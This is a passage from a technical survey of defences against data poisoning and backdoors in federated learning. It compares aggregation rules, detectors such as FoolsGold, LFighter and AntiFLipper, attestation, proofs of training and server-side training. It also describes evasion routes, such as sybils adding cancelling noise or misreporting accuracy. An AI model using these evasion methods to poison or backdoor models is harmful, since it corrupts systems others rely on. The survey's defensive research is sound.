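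These errors carry over to the trained model. Peng and colleagues measure the squared length of the honest loss's gradient, averaged over training. This average would approach zero if the model settled at a stationary point of the honest loss. After long training, it is still of order $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust aggregator and $\delta^2A^2$ for the mean.

The comparison covers the mean, the trimmed mean, centred clipping and FABA. Centred clipping starts from a reference point, shortens any update that lies too far from it, and then averages. FABA repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average of those that remain, until it has removed one update for each supposed attacker. The table gives the order of each error when $A$ is of the same order as $\xi$.

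| Rule | Order of the error | At $\delta=0.1$ | At $\delta=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | $0.010\,\xi^2$ | $0.09\,\xi^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | $0.016\,\xi^2$ | $0.56\,\xi^2$ |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | $0.10\,\xi^2$ | $0.30\,\xi^2$ |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | $0.020\,\xi^2$ | $9.0\,\xi^2$ |
| Lower bound for any rule | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | $0.010\,\xi^2$ | $0.09\,\xi^2$ |

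The figures omit constant factors, so they describe how the errors grow but not how large they are. The constants are large. With $A=\xi$, the full upper bound for the mean is $15\delta^2\xi^2$, which is 120 times the full lower bound of $\delta^2\xi^2/8$. The full bound for the trimmed mean can also contain a factor equal to the number of honest clients.

The lower bound, whose general form is $\delta^2\min\{A^2,\xi^2\}$, applies to every method that cannot identify the honest clients in advance. Its proof resembles the earlier example of eight clients centred on 0 and two centred on 1, where the server cannot distinguish poisoned clients from unusual honest ones.

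This proves that no rule can improve on the mean by more than a constant factor when $A$ is at most on the order of $\xi$. It doesn't prove that the other rules do worse, because the table gives only upper bounds on their error.

### When the result holds and when it fails

The result requires honest clients to differ from one another about as much as poisoned clients differ from the honest average. They do when each client holds a single class that no other client has. For softmax regression with nine honest clients and ten classes, Peng and colleagues' formulas then imply that $\xi$ is at least 0.8 times the length of the largest average input and $A$ is at most 6.3 times that length. These bounds allow $A$ to be almost eight times $\xi$, but the two were close in their experiments.

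With evenly mixed data, honest clients have similar gradients and $\xi$ is small, but flipped labels still produce a large $A$. Suppose $A=10\xi$ and $\delta=0.1$. The error is then of order $1.0\,\xi^2$ for the mean and $0.016\,\xi^2$ for the trimmed mean. If we ignore constants, the trimmed mean has the smaller error once $A/\xi$ exceeds $1/(1-2\delta)$. This threshold is 1.25 when a tenth of clients are poisoned and 2.5 when three tenths are.

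This analysis has two other practical limits. The error measures how well the model fits honest data overall, and a backdoor may leave that fit almost unchanged, so a small error does not rule one out. The clients in the analysis also send a message after every step, whereas clients in federated averaging may take hundreds of steps before sending one.

### One poisoned client in ten

In Peng and colleagues' main experiments, one of ten clients flipped its labels, using either a fixed mapping or the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. When each client held one class, the mean was the most accurate aggregation rule for softmax regression, for a small network on MNIST and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. This generally held with two or three poisoned clients. With evenly mixed data, the mean was clearly the worst rule for softmax regression, but almost every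 rule brought the neural networks close to their accuracy without an attack.

The one-class test is unusual because, with ten classes and ten clients, each client held the only examples of its class. Even a perfect filter would have left the model with no correct examples of the poisoned client's class, and a rule that rejected an honest client would have lost another whole class.

Tests with a range of label mixtures are more informative. They used the small network on MNIST and included LFighter, a detector proposed in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022). The table gives accuracy in per cent. Smaller Dirichlet parameters mean more uneven data, and "all" means the poisoned client flipped all its labels.

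| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 94.4 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| 1 | All | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | None | 94.3 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| 0.03 | All | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
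| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

Without an attack, the mean's accuracy stayed near 94% however uneven the data was. The other rules lost accuracy as the data became more uneven, and the trimmed mean lost 14 points at the most extreme setting.

Under attack, whether the mean was the better choice depended on both the heterogeneity of the data and the strength of the attack. At a parameter of 0.1, which other researchers already call strong skew, FABA and LFighter beat the mean by 11 points when the attacker flipped every label. When the attacker flipped 60% of them, the mean reached 93.7%, compared with 93.8% for LFighter and 90.0% for FABA. At 0.01, the mean was best at every strength of attack. Peng and colleagues recommend the mean for "sufficiently heterogeneous" data, and these figures suggest that the data has to be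 very uneven, or the attack weak. The differences between neighbouring settings are sometimes erratic, and the results include no measure of variation between runs.

### FoolsGold: clients that are too similar

Several researchers have built detectors for the particular traces that flipped labels leave. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold for an attacker who runs many accounts, known as sybils, with the same goal. Most robust aggregators penalise clients for being unusual, but FoolsGold penalises them for resembling one another. In its full form it works as follows:

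1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds, because single updates are noisy.
2. For each pair of clients, it computes the cosine similarity of these totals, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.
3. Each client's weight starts at one minus its highest similarity to any other client. An adjustment reduces the penalty on honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.
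4. The server divides all weights by the largest one, replaces each weight $\alpha$ with $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+0.5$, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1.

Suppose the most distinctive client has a highest similarity of 0.2 to any other client, and two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. The distinctive client gets a weight of 1 and the sybils get 0. But two honest hospitals with a similarity of 0.7 to each other would also get 0.

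In Fung and colleagues' main test on MNIST, each of ten honest clients held one digit. Under plain averaging, two malicious clients that labelled 1s as 7s made the model misread 96.2% of 1s. FoolsGold prevented the attack with nine such clients, and even with 990 malicious accounts and only ten honest clients. In tests with five attackers, the attack succeeded against FoolsGold less than 1% of the time, whether clients held one class each, the same mixture, or something in between.

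FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker because it looks for clients with similar updates, and a lone poisoned client has no match. It is therefore a poor fit for an insider at one of ten hospitals. An attacker with several clients might exploit the same weakness by poisoning each client's data to confuse a different pair of labels. Fung and colleagues describe another way to evade detection, in which sybils add noise to their updates that cancels out in the sum, but an attacker who can only poison data can't do this.

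FoolsGold relies on honest clients being different from one another, so it should benefit from heterogeneity. In practice, though, some honest clients are often close together while others are far apart, and FoolsGold can penalise the similar ones. On a set of network-intrusion records, it penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the attacker. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on MNIST, with uneven data and several local passes, accuracy across seven data-poisoning attacks averaged only 24.8% with FoolsGold, compared with 83.6% with the mean. They attribute such failures to settings that do not adapt to the dataset.

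### LFighter: a cluster in the output layer

LFighter examines the gradients of the output layer, where each class has its own set of weights. If a client relabels 1s as 7s, its gradients for those two classes differ from those of honest clients, and the difference grows as training proceeds. The server groups clients by these gradients and discards the smaller, denser cluster as poisoned.

*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* claims the method is effective however the data is distributed, with up to half of the clients malicious. Later tests contradict the claim about data distribution. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy from experiments by Rahman and colleagues, in which eight of 20 clients swapped all their labels between pairs of classes. Moderate and strong skew correspond to Dirichlet parameters of 1 and 0.1. FLTrust weights each update by how well its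 direction agrees with that of an update the server computes from a small set of clean examples, here 100 images.

| Defence | Even data | Moderate skew | Strong skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 42.1% | 44.2% | 43.8% |
| Median | 62.9% | 57.9% | – |
| Multi-Krum | 72.9% | 60.8% | – |
| FLTrust | 63.1% | 69.2% | 39.3% |
| LFighter | 73.2% | 59.0% | 41.6% |
| AntiFLipper | 73.3% | 72.0% | 49.1% |

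When data was spread evenly across clients, LFighter found every attacker and excluded no honest client. Under moderate skew it found 46% of attackers, and its accuracy varied by 13 points between runs. Under strong skew it found only 21% and wrongly excluded 28% of honest clients, so it did slightly worse than mean aggregation. An honest client that holds mostly one class also has unusual output gradients, which probably explains why LFighter confused honest clients with attackers.

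LFighter performed much better in Peng and colleagues' tests, where it reached 94.0% on MNIST under even stronger skew. But those tests had one attacker in ten clients, an easier dataset and a smaller network.

The same table shows that ordinary robust aggregators can be useful against label flipping. When 40% of clients were malicious, Multi-Krum and the median beat the mean by large margins, even under moderate skew. Excluding a few honest clients did little harm compared with so many wrong labels.

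### AntiFLipper: accuracy adjusted for each client's labels

AntiFLipper, the defence that Rahman and colleagues proposed, uses a signal that the update does not contain. Before training, each client tests the current model on its own data and reports, for each class, how many examples it has and how many the model got right. The server pools the reports to estimate the model's accuracy on every class, $\hat A_k$. If a share $\pi_{jk}$ of client $j$'s examples have label $k$, and its overall accuracy is $a_j$, the server computes

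$$r_j=a_j-\sum_k\pi_{jk}\hat A_k ,$$

the difference between the client's accuracy and what its label mix would suggest.

Suppose the model has only two classes and recognises 95% of cats and 60% of dogs. A client with 20% cats and 80% dogs should report 67% accuracy, and one with 80% cats and 20% dogs should report 88%. The lower accuracy alone is not a sign of poisoning. If the second client swaps all its labels, its data appears to contain 20% cats and 80% dogs, so the server expects 67%. The model's predictions match only 12% of the swapped labels, which is 55 points below the expected accuracy.

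The server also compares the direction of each client's output-layer update with that of the median update. It gives less weight in the average to clients that do badly on these checks, and excludes those that repeatedly do badly, up to 40% of all clients.

Under moderate skew, AntiFLipper found all the attackers and excluded no honest clients. It adjusts accuracies for label mix. When the server skipped this adjustment in a strongly skewed federation without attackers, it excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest clients, and the model's accuracy fell to 16.3%.

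Finding every attacker does not always improve the model. With 10% of clients malicious, accuracy was 74.1% with AntiFLipper and 74.3% with the mean. When 40% of clients flipped a quarter of their labels, AntiFLipper was less accurate than the mean (72.1% versus 73.6%) because excluding those clients also removed their correctly labelled examples.

The adjustment is weaker under strong skew, when attackers can hold most of the examples of a class. Their own reports then lower the accuracy that the server expects for that class, which hides part of the poison. AntiFLipper still found 23 of 24 attackers over three runs, but more slowly, and the model reached only 49.1% accuracy. Without attackers, the model reached 54.3% with AntiFLipper and 57.6% with the mean. These results varied by about ten points between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

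AntiFLipper detected only one attacker in 24 under strong skew when attackers trained on flipped labels but reported results for the original ones. A data-only attacker cannot create this mismatch if the client software computes the report from the same labels it trains on. The reports also reveal how many examples of each class a client holds, which a hospital may consider confidential.

### Defences in 2,040 settings

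Most papers test a defence against the attack it was built for. The FLPoison benchmark of Zhang and colleagues instead paired each of 15 attacks with each of 17 defences on two datasets. It tested every pair with even and uneven data, and with clients sending updates either after every step or after several passes, for a total of 2,040 settings.

On average across the defences, flipped labels produced the intended mistake 26.6% of the time on MNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-10, while BadNets succeeded almost three quarters of the time on both. These averages do not show how much the defences reduced either attack's success, because the published results for individual rules, including the mean, do not separate the two attacks.

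Each rule's result is an average over seven attacks that poison data, five of which also alter the training or the update. The table compares these averages with results against eight attacks that forge updates. FLAME, one of the defences, groups updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, shortens long ones and adds noise.

| Rule | Built mainly for | Accuracy under forged updates, MNIST | Success of attacks that poison data, MNIST | Success of attacks that poison data, CIFAR-10 |
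|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | – | 62.4% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Trimmed mean | Forged updates | 59.1% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Median | Forged updates | 72.5% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Centred clipping | Forged updates | 66.8% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
| Multi-Krum | Forged updates | 57.2% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| FLTrust | Forged updates | 92.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| Norm clipping | Backdoors | 77.9% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| FLAME | Backdoors | 76.6% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
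| FoolsGold | Sybils with poisoned data | 70.3% | 47.9% | Failed to run |

A defence's original purpose does not reliably predict which attacks it stops. Multi-Krum was designed to stop forged updates, but did worse than the mean against them on MNIST. It was, however, among the best defences against the data-poisoning attacks, and its average of 8.6% on CIFAR-10 suggests that it stopped BadNets. Norm clipping was proposed as a defence against backdoors but hardly reduced their success, though it raised accuracy under forged updates by more than 15 points. The trimmed mean and centred clipping gave little protection against the data-poisoning attacks.

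When clients had uneven CIFAR-10 data and sent an update after every step, Multi-Krum reduced the attacks' success from 62.0% under the mean to 8.8%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 55.0% to 52.0%. Multi-Krum was more accurate than the mean when the data was even (73.7% compared with 65.9%) and when clients with uneven data made several passes before sending an update (71.9% compared with 69.5%). Excluding honest clients may therefore reduce accuracy less in ordinary federated averaging than in Peng and colleagues' experiments, where clients sent a message after every step.

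These rules also differ in how much server time they take. In a test with 20 identical updates from a network of 11 million parameters, Rahman and colleagues measured 0.18 seconds per round for the mean, 0.17 for AntiFLipper, 0.21 for LFighter and 4.1 for Multi-Krum.

### What to test before replacing the mean

A defender should first run the proposed rule with no attacker, on data divided as it is among the real clients. Besides overall accuracy, the defender needs the accuracy for each client and each class, and a record of which clients the rule excluded. A rule might exclude the same hospital in every round without changing overall accuracy much.

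A pilot can also estimate $\xi$ and $A$. Each organisation computes a gradient on its correct labels, and a few compute a second one on a copy with flipped labels. The distances of the correct gradients from their average give $\xi$, and the distances of the flipped-label gradients from that same average give $A$. Both change during training, so the pilot needs to measure them at several stages. If they are close, the theory implies that no rule can do much better than the mean against flipped labels. If $A$ is much larger, a robust rule could help.

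The simulated attacks should include the smallest number of clients that an attacker could plausibly control, and clients with only some of their labels flipped. A defence is most likely to do more harm than good in these cases. Triggers need a separate test, since a rule that handles flipped labels may fail to stop a backdoor. Clients should take as many local steps as they will in real use, and the comparison should include norm bounding and dataset caps, which do not exclude any client. If the organisers plan to use secure aggregation, the server cannot run most of these filters.

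In Peng and colleagues' tests with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, LFighter was 2.4 points less accurate than the mean when nobody attacked and 11.2 points more accurate when the poisoned client flipped all its labels. If those were the only two possibilities and only average accuracy mattered, LFighter would be worth using once the chance of an attack exceeded about 17%. With a parameter of 0.01, it was less accurate than the mean in both cases, so it would not be worth using however likely an attack was.

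## What becomes possible when the client software can be trusted?

If organisers can verify the client software, an attacker can change the data but can't forge updates. The software can also inspect training examples that the server never sees. Verification methods differ greatly in the resources they need, but they all check how a client processed its data and can't show that the data is true.

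### Checking the phone and the app

On Android, a Google service called Play Integrity checks whether a request comes from an unmodified app on a genuine device. MacDonald and Herwig (2026), in *AttestLens*, describe how it works:

1. The developer ties the check to one request, using either a one-time number or a fingerprint of the request, so that nobody can reuse an old result.
2. The phone gathers evidence about its own state and the app's, and sends it to Google.
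3. Google returns a signed and encrypted verdict.
4. The app's own server reads the verdict and decides whether to accept the request.

A federated server can require such a check before it accepts an update. Bonawitz and colleagues used an earlier form of Android attestation in their 2019 system because devices took part anonymously, so the server could not rely on user accounts. The researchers say only that it gives "some protection against data poisoning" through compromised devices.

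On newer phones the check is hard to fake. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, it depends on a key that Google places in the phone's secure hardware. The *Attestation compatibility guide* from GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, describes extracting such a key as the only practical way around hardware attestation. The remedy is to revoke misused keys. But the verdict describes the phone only at the time of the check. An attacker who later exploits a bug in the running app may be able to alter the training without changing the installed software.

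Few Android apps use Play Integrity. In April 2025, MacDonald and Herwig collected 125,421 apps and searched them for traces of Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet. Roughly 90% of the apps in each category contained neither. About three quarters of the banking apps with either one relied only on SafetyNet, which Google had shut down that January. MacDonald and Herwig did not examine apps that use federated learning separately. The check uses few of a phone's resources, but Google allows only 10,000 requests a day by default, so a large federation would need a higher quota.

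### Recording the training run

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, designed a system called Sentinel that checks the training itself. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that is isolated from the device's other software and can sign statements about what the device has run. Sentinel works as follows:

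1. The developers add instructions to the training program that log its path through the code and its use of important variables.
2. The program loads the dataset and settings such as the learning rate, and makes them read-only before training starts.
3. The trusted part of the processor stores the log. At the end of the round, it signs the log together with the update and a one-time number from the server.
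4. The server checks that the program took the expected path and that, for example, the model's weights changed only through proper training steps. It discards the update if they did not.

On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, recording made training 8.7% to 20% slower and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server needed under seven milliseconds to check each log. The logs grew in proportion to the number of examples, up to 119 kilobytes for one pass over 256 images. At that rate, a client with 20,000 images would send about nine megabytes of logs per pass.

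In simulations with 100 clients, backdoors succeeded 0% of the time with Sentinel and up to 99.9% of the time with Krum. The simulated attackers either redirected the program to malicious code or replaced the update in memory. Zhang, Jin and colleagues call the second method a "data-only attack", a software security term that refers to tampering with a program's variables instead of its instructions, not to poisoning training examples. If an attacker altered the training examples before the program loaded them, the log would look normal and the server would accept the update.

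### Proving the training with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the special hardware. It lets a client convince the server that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers that went into it. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes how this works for training:

1. The client sends a commitment to its dataset, a kind of sealed fingerprint that hides the data but prevents the client from later swapping it for other data.
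2. The training procedure takes the form of a fixed network of arithmetic operations, with the examples and labels as private inputs.
3. The client runs the calculation and produces a commitment to the new parameters, along with a proof.
4. The server checks the proof against the two commitments.

*ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to a popular method for building decision trees, defines the guarantee precisely. Anyone who can produce a valid proof must know a dataset from which correct training yields the model. For a federated client $i$, the equivalent statement is

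$$u_i = T(w_t, D)\quad\text{for some dataset } D \text{ that the client knows.}$$

This is almost the definition of an attainable update. A proof of training therefore limits a forger to what a data-only attacker can do, but it doesn't restrict the data-only attacker.

The commitment does add a restriction if clients have to make it before the first round. The poison can then no longer change during training, so an online attacker becomes an offline one. This would stop the attack of Bouaziz and colleagues, which computes new poisoned images at every step. This requirement would suit a hospital with a fixed archive better than a keyboard whose users produce new text every day.

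The main drawback is that producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself, because the proof has to cover the arithmetic of every training step. Where suitable hardware is available, a signed log needs much less computation.

### Moving the training to trusted servers

Phones rarely have hardware that can attest a whole training run. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, note that trusted execution environments are not widely available on devices, and that training code often has to run inside other companies' apps. Their design for Google therefore uses trusted hardware only on the server. Its purpose is privacy, and it works in four steps:

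1. The phone receives a public key from a key service that runs in trusted hardware. It also receives a policy listing the programs that may process its data.
2. The phone checks that the key service's software and the policy carry valid endorsements and appear in a public log, where outsiders can inspect them.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to the listed programs, which also run in trusted hardware.

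Meta has a similar system for collecting statistics. Before a phone sends anything, it checks the server program's fingerprint and settings, and the origin of the encryption key, according to *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024).

In Google's first version, phones could still compute updates and upload them in encrypted form. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, which now trains models for Gboard, where phones upload encrypted training examples and the servers do all the training.

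The change also limits poisoning, although that was not its purpose. The server no longer accepts updates from phones, so nobody can forge one. A phone with altered software can still send any invented examples, but it can contribute only data. The data-only assumption therefore holds even if the organisers cannot trust any phone, provided that no malformed upload can exploit a bug in the program that reads it.

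Daly and colleagues compared the old and new systems on two keyboard models:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: phones that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Japanese model: period in which they contributed | 38 days | about 6 days |
| English model: most rounds in which one phone's data could appear | 8 | 3 |
| English model: fewest rounds between two appearances | 561 | 1,822 |

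The English figures are for 5,000 rounds of training. In the old system, the server was more likely to pick phones that were often available or that were available at unpopular times. That favoured an attacker who kept phones charged and on wi-fi. In the new system, all uploads take part about equally often. The Japanese model trained for 3,000 rounds, each using data from 6,500 phones. That gives 19.5 million places for 17.8 million uploads, so each upload was used about 1.1 times on average, however often its phone was available.

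Trusted server code can also enforce limits that altered phones cannot evade. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes a system that finds words missing from Gboard's dictionaries. The server program limits how many words each phone can contribute, then counts the words, adds random noise to the counts and keeps only words whose count is above a threshold. In two days it found 3,600 missing Indonesian words. A single phone has little influence on such a list, but a large group that types the same invented word could still get it accepted.

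The server program might also examine the content of uploads. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a language model that runs in trusted hardware and answers questions about how people use the Recorder app on Pixel phones, such as what topic they are discussing. Google built this model to study product use, but a similar one could look for suspicious training examples without showing them to anyone.

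Server-side training has its own drawbacks. Google has used the system only for models of up to ten million parameters, and Daly and colleagues expect that much larger ones may need graphics processors inside the trusted environment. Eichner and colleagues found that trusted hardware slows programs most when they move large amounts of data. People's examples also leave their phones, though only in encrypted form, so their privacy depends on the hardware.

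That hardware is imperfect. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026), Google employees identified several side channels (indirect signals that leak information about a computation) in their own platform. An insider could use them to get around the platform's privacy guarantees. Such leaks are a bigger problem for privacy than for poisoning, because reading someone's data does not let a client forge an update.

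Eichner and colleagues suggest that organisations could also pool their data in trusted hardware instead of each running its own part of the training. Hospitals that did this would no longer have to verify one another's training software, but they would have to agree to let encrypted records leave their buildings.

### Secure aggregation and filters that cannot see

In many federations, training stays on the clients, and secure aggregation hides their individual updates from the server. In one common form, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of +0.5, +0.2 and −0.1. A and B share 7, A and C share 3, and B and C share 4.

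| Client | Calculation | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 + 7 − 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 0.2 − 7 + 4 | −2.8 |
| C | −0.1 + 3 − 4 | −1.1 |

The secret numbers cancel in the sum, so the server learns that the updates add up to 0.6, but the individual messages contain nothing a filter could use. Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning*, describe this as a conflict between research on methods that hide updates from the server and research on methods that need to inspect them.

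Trusted server hardware can resolve the conflict, because a filter inside it can compare updates that the operator never sees. Google has since added a stricter form of privacy that would make such filtering impossible again. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, argue that researchers will keep finding new side channels, so privacy should not depend on hardware alone. In their system, each phone sends its encrypted contribution in a single message, and the server adds up the contributions while they are still encrypted, so no individual value appears unencrypted in the server's memory, even inside the trusted hardware. Google is applying the system to statistics about Android's on-device safety features, where it needs only totals.

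Another solution is to make clients prove that their hidden updates obey a rule. In 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggested zero-knowledge proofs as a way to show that an update has certain agreed properties. Three later systems do this:

- In RoFL, each client sends a commitment to its update and a proof that the update stays within a size limit.
- In EIFFeL, each client divides its update into secret shares among the other clients, which help the server check it against a public rule.
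- ACORN adds proofs of limited size to a secure aggregation protocol.

In the earlier example with five clients, a size limit of 1 would exclude the forged update of +50 but not the poisoned update of −0.4, which is smaller in magnitude than the honest update of +0.6.

If the client software can be trusted, a proof that each encrypted update has length at most 1 adds almost nothing, because the software can shorten any longer update before encrypting it. The proof would be useful only as a backup in case an attacker defeated the attestation.

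Honest client software could also take over some of the server's filtering. In *ByzSFL* (2025), the server sends every client a reference gradient. Each client uses it to calculate the weight of its own update, encrypts the weighted update and proves that the arithmetic is correct. Verified software could do the same calculation without the proof. This would allow weighting under secure aggregation, but only for rules that need no information about other clients' updates, which rules out Multi-Krum because it compares every pair of updates.

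### Inspecting examples before training

Trusted client software can also check the data itself, with little overhead and without revealing the data to anyone. These checks fail against an attacker who controls the code, because altered software can ignore a limit on the number of examples, train on examples that the filter rejected, or skip training and send a forged result. AntiFLipper, for example, missed almost every attacker under strong data skew once the attackers' accuracy reports no longer matched the labels they trained on.

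The simplest check is a cap on dataset size, which Shejwalkar and colleagues recommended. Another check rejects impossible values, such as the out-of-range pixels in the counter-gradient attack of Farhadkhani and colleagues. The two checks work better together, because the range check forces such an attacker to use more examples and the cap limits how many they can have.

A duplicate check compares short fingerprints of the examples. It would have reduced the 1,000 identical sandal pictures in Bhagoji and colleagues' experiment to one. It would miss slightly noisy copies; catching those requires a test for near-duplicates. Such a test also removes some honest data, since people often type the same phrase and hospitals often scan the same patient twice.

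### Finding and correcting wrong labels

An example with a wrong label usually has a high loss under a model that has already learned the task. In the earlier three-class example, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and class 3 a probability of 0.03. The loss is $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.11$ with the correct label and $-\ln 0.03 \approx 3.51$ with the flipped one. Client software that dropped every example with a loss above 2 would remove this one only if its label had been flipped.

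The same rule can fail in several ways:

- Early in training, a model with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1. Every example then has a loss of about 2.3, whatever its label.
- An honest example of a rare disease can have as high a loss as a wrong label. Dropping it removes the kind of data for which a hospital may have joined the federation.
- An altered input with a correct label can have a low loss.
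- Once the model has learned a backdoor, the poisoned examples also have a low loss, so the filter has to work before the backdoor takes hold.

FedCorr (2022) corrects suspicious labels instead of discarding the examples. It first identifies clients whose labels seem unreliable by measuring how irregular the model's predictions are on their data. On those clients, it picks out the examples with high losses and replaces their labels if the shared model gives a different label a high probability. It then trains on the more reliable clients, corrects further labels and finally trains on all clients' data. FedNoRo, a successor from 2023, compares losses class by class, so that it does not flag a client as mislabelled just because it has many examples of a difficult class.

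Both methods were designed to fix honest mistakes, and a deliberate attacker's labels can be harder to correct. Correction should work well against a contractor who flips labels on a few clients if the shared model is still accurate. It could also restore the label "dog" to a stamped picture of a dog if the model had not yet learned the backdoor. But if most clients that hold a class have the same wrong labels, the model learns those labels and may "correct" the honest ones. Relabelling can do more harm than dropping an example, because a mistake by the software adds a new wrong label.

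### Clipping each example's gradient

Client software can also reduce the effect of a wrong label without identifying it, by capping the length of each example's gradient at $C$ before averaging the batch. The flipped example above has a gradient of length 1.33, about ten times its length with the correct label. With $C=0.13$, both gradients would have the same length. A server cannot do this in federated learning, because it receives only the summed update from a client's whole training run.

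*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) studied this method in central training, with random noise added to the clipped gradients. The researchers first compared clean and poisoned gradients. In one test, they added 100 pictures of a dress overlaid with a coat, all labelled "dress", to 10,800 ordinary pictures of dresses and coats. The poisoned examples had longer gradients than the clean ones, and the difference was greater when they retrained a model that had already learned the clean data.

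They then tested the defence on records of purchases and two sets of images:

- It halved the loss of accuracy from randomly flipped labels.
- It stopped an attack that used a single poisoned example to make the model misclassify a chosen input. When the attacker could use several poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them.
- It did little against a strong attack on overall accuracy, which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic.

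The defence helped even when the researchers added too little noise to protect privacy. It should help less while the model is still uncertain, because correct and wrong labels then produce gradients of similar length, as in El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's experiments.

Clipping becomes more useful in combination with a cap on dataset size. Suppose a client makes $E$ passes over at most $n$ examples, in batches of $B$, with plain gradient descent and learning rate $\eta$. It takes $En/B$ steps, and no step is longer than $\eta C$, so

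$$\lVert u_i\rVert \le \eta\, C\,\frac{En}{B}.$$

With five passes over the data, batches of ten, a learning rate of 0.01 and a clipping bound of $C=1$, a cap of 200 examples limits a client's update to a length of 1. With 20,000 examples, the limit would be 100. By clipping and capping, the organisers can guarantee short updates under secure aggregation without requiring a proof from clients. The direction of an update can still be harmful, and clipping also reduces the influence of difficult honest examples.

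### Signed records of where data came from

Data can also carry evidence of its origin. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, designed a system called SLAPP for small devices with sensors, such as smart light bulbs. Standard proofs that a device has run a program assume that the program receives no outside input and keeps no data between runs. Training needs both, because the device collects readings over time and receives new model parameters from the server. SLAPP covers the whole sequence:

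1. The device takes a sensor reading with approved code and adds it to a stored dataset. Only approved code can change that dataset.
2. The server later sends the current parameters and the training settings.
3. The device trains on the stored readings and signs a proof that covers the code, the inputs and the result.
4. The server checks the proof without seeing any of the readings.

An attacker who took over the device's ordinary software could not add invented readings to the training data. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes built prototypes on a cheap development board and report a small overhead in time and memory. They assume that the approved code has no exploitable bugs and exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

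A hospital could apply the same idea to its records. A scanner would sign each image, the reporting system would sign each diagnosis with the doctor's name and the time, and the training software would reject any record whose signature did not match. This would stop a clerk who edits stored records, one of the most likely data-only attackers in a federation of institutions. If the hospital later found a poisoned record, the signatures would help it find every other record from the same doctor.

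A signed record can still be false. A doctor can sign a false diagnosis, and a person can warm a thermometer with their hand or hold a marked object in front of a camera. Someone who types the same misleading phrase on their own phone every day would pass attestation and a proof of training, because the program ran correctly, and a check of origin, because a real person typed the phrase. To recognise the phrase as misleading, the organisers need other evidence about what people normally type, and they then have to distinguish an attacker from an honest user with unusual habits.

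## What can be proved against any data-only attacker?

An attacker can pass for an unusual honest user, so no defence can remove every effect of poisoned data. Theorists have calculated how much error an attacker can always cause. Other researchers have designed training methods that guarantee poisoning within a stated limit cannot change a given prediction.

### Many phones, few examples each

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) studies a simplified keyboard problem in which a server estimates how often people type each possible next word after a given phrase. Each phone supplies $m$ examples. A fraction $\alpha$ of the phones are malicious and may supply anything. Each honest person's word probabilities may lie up to a distance $d$ from the ones the server wants to learn.

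The server in this problem has access to all the examples. A federated server has less information, all of which comes from the clients' datasets if the client software is honest. The limits therefore apply to federated learning too.

When there are only two possible words, no method can guarantee an error in a word's probability below

$$d+\frac{\alpha}{2\sqrt{2m}},$$

even with infinitely many phones. Suppose 10% of phones are malicious and $d$ is 0.02. With 50 examples per phone, the limit is 0.025. With 5,000, it is 0.0205.

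The second term shrinks as each phone supplies more data. To go unnoticed, the malicious phones have to make the whole collection look as if it came from a different set of word probabilities. More examples per phone make two similar sets of probabilities easier to tell apart, so the attacker can shift the estimate only by an amount of order $\alpha/\sqrt m$.

The first term would remain even if nobody attacked, because honest people might all differ from the target in the same direction, and no amount of their data would reveal that difference.

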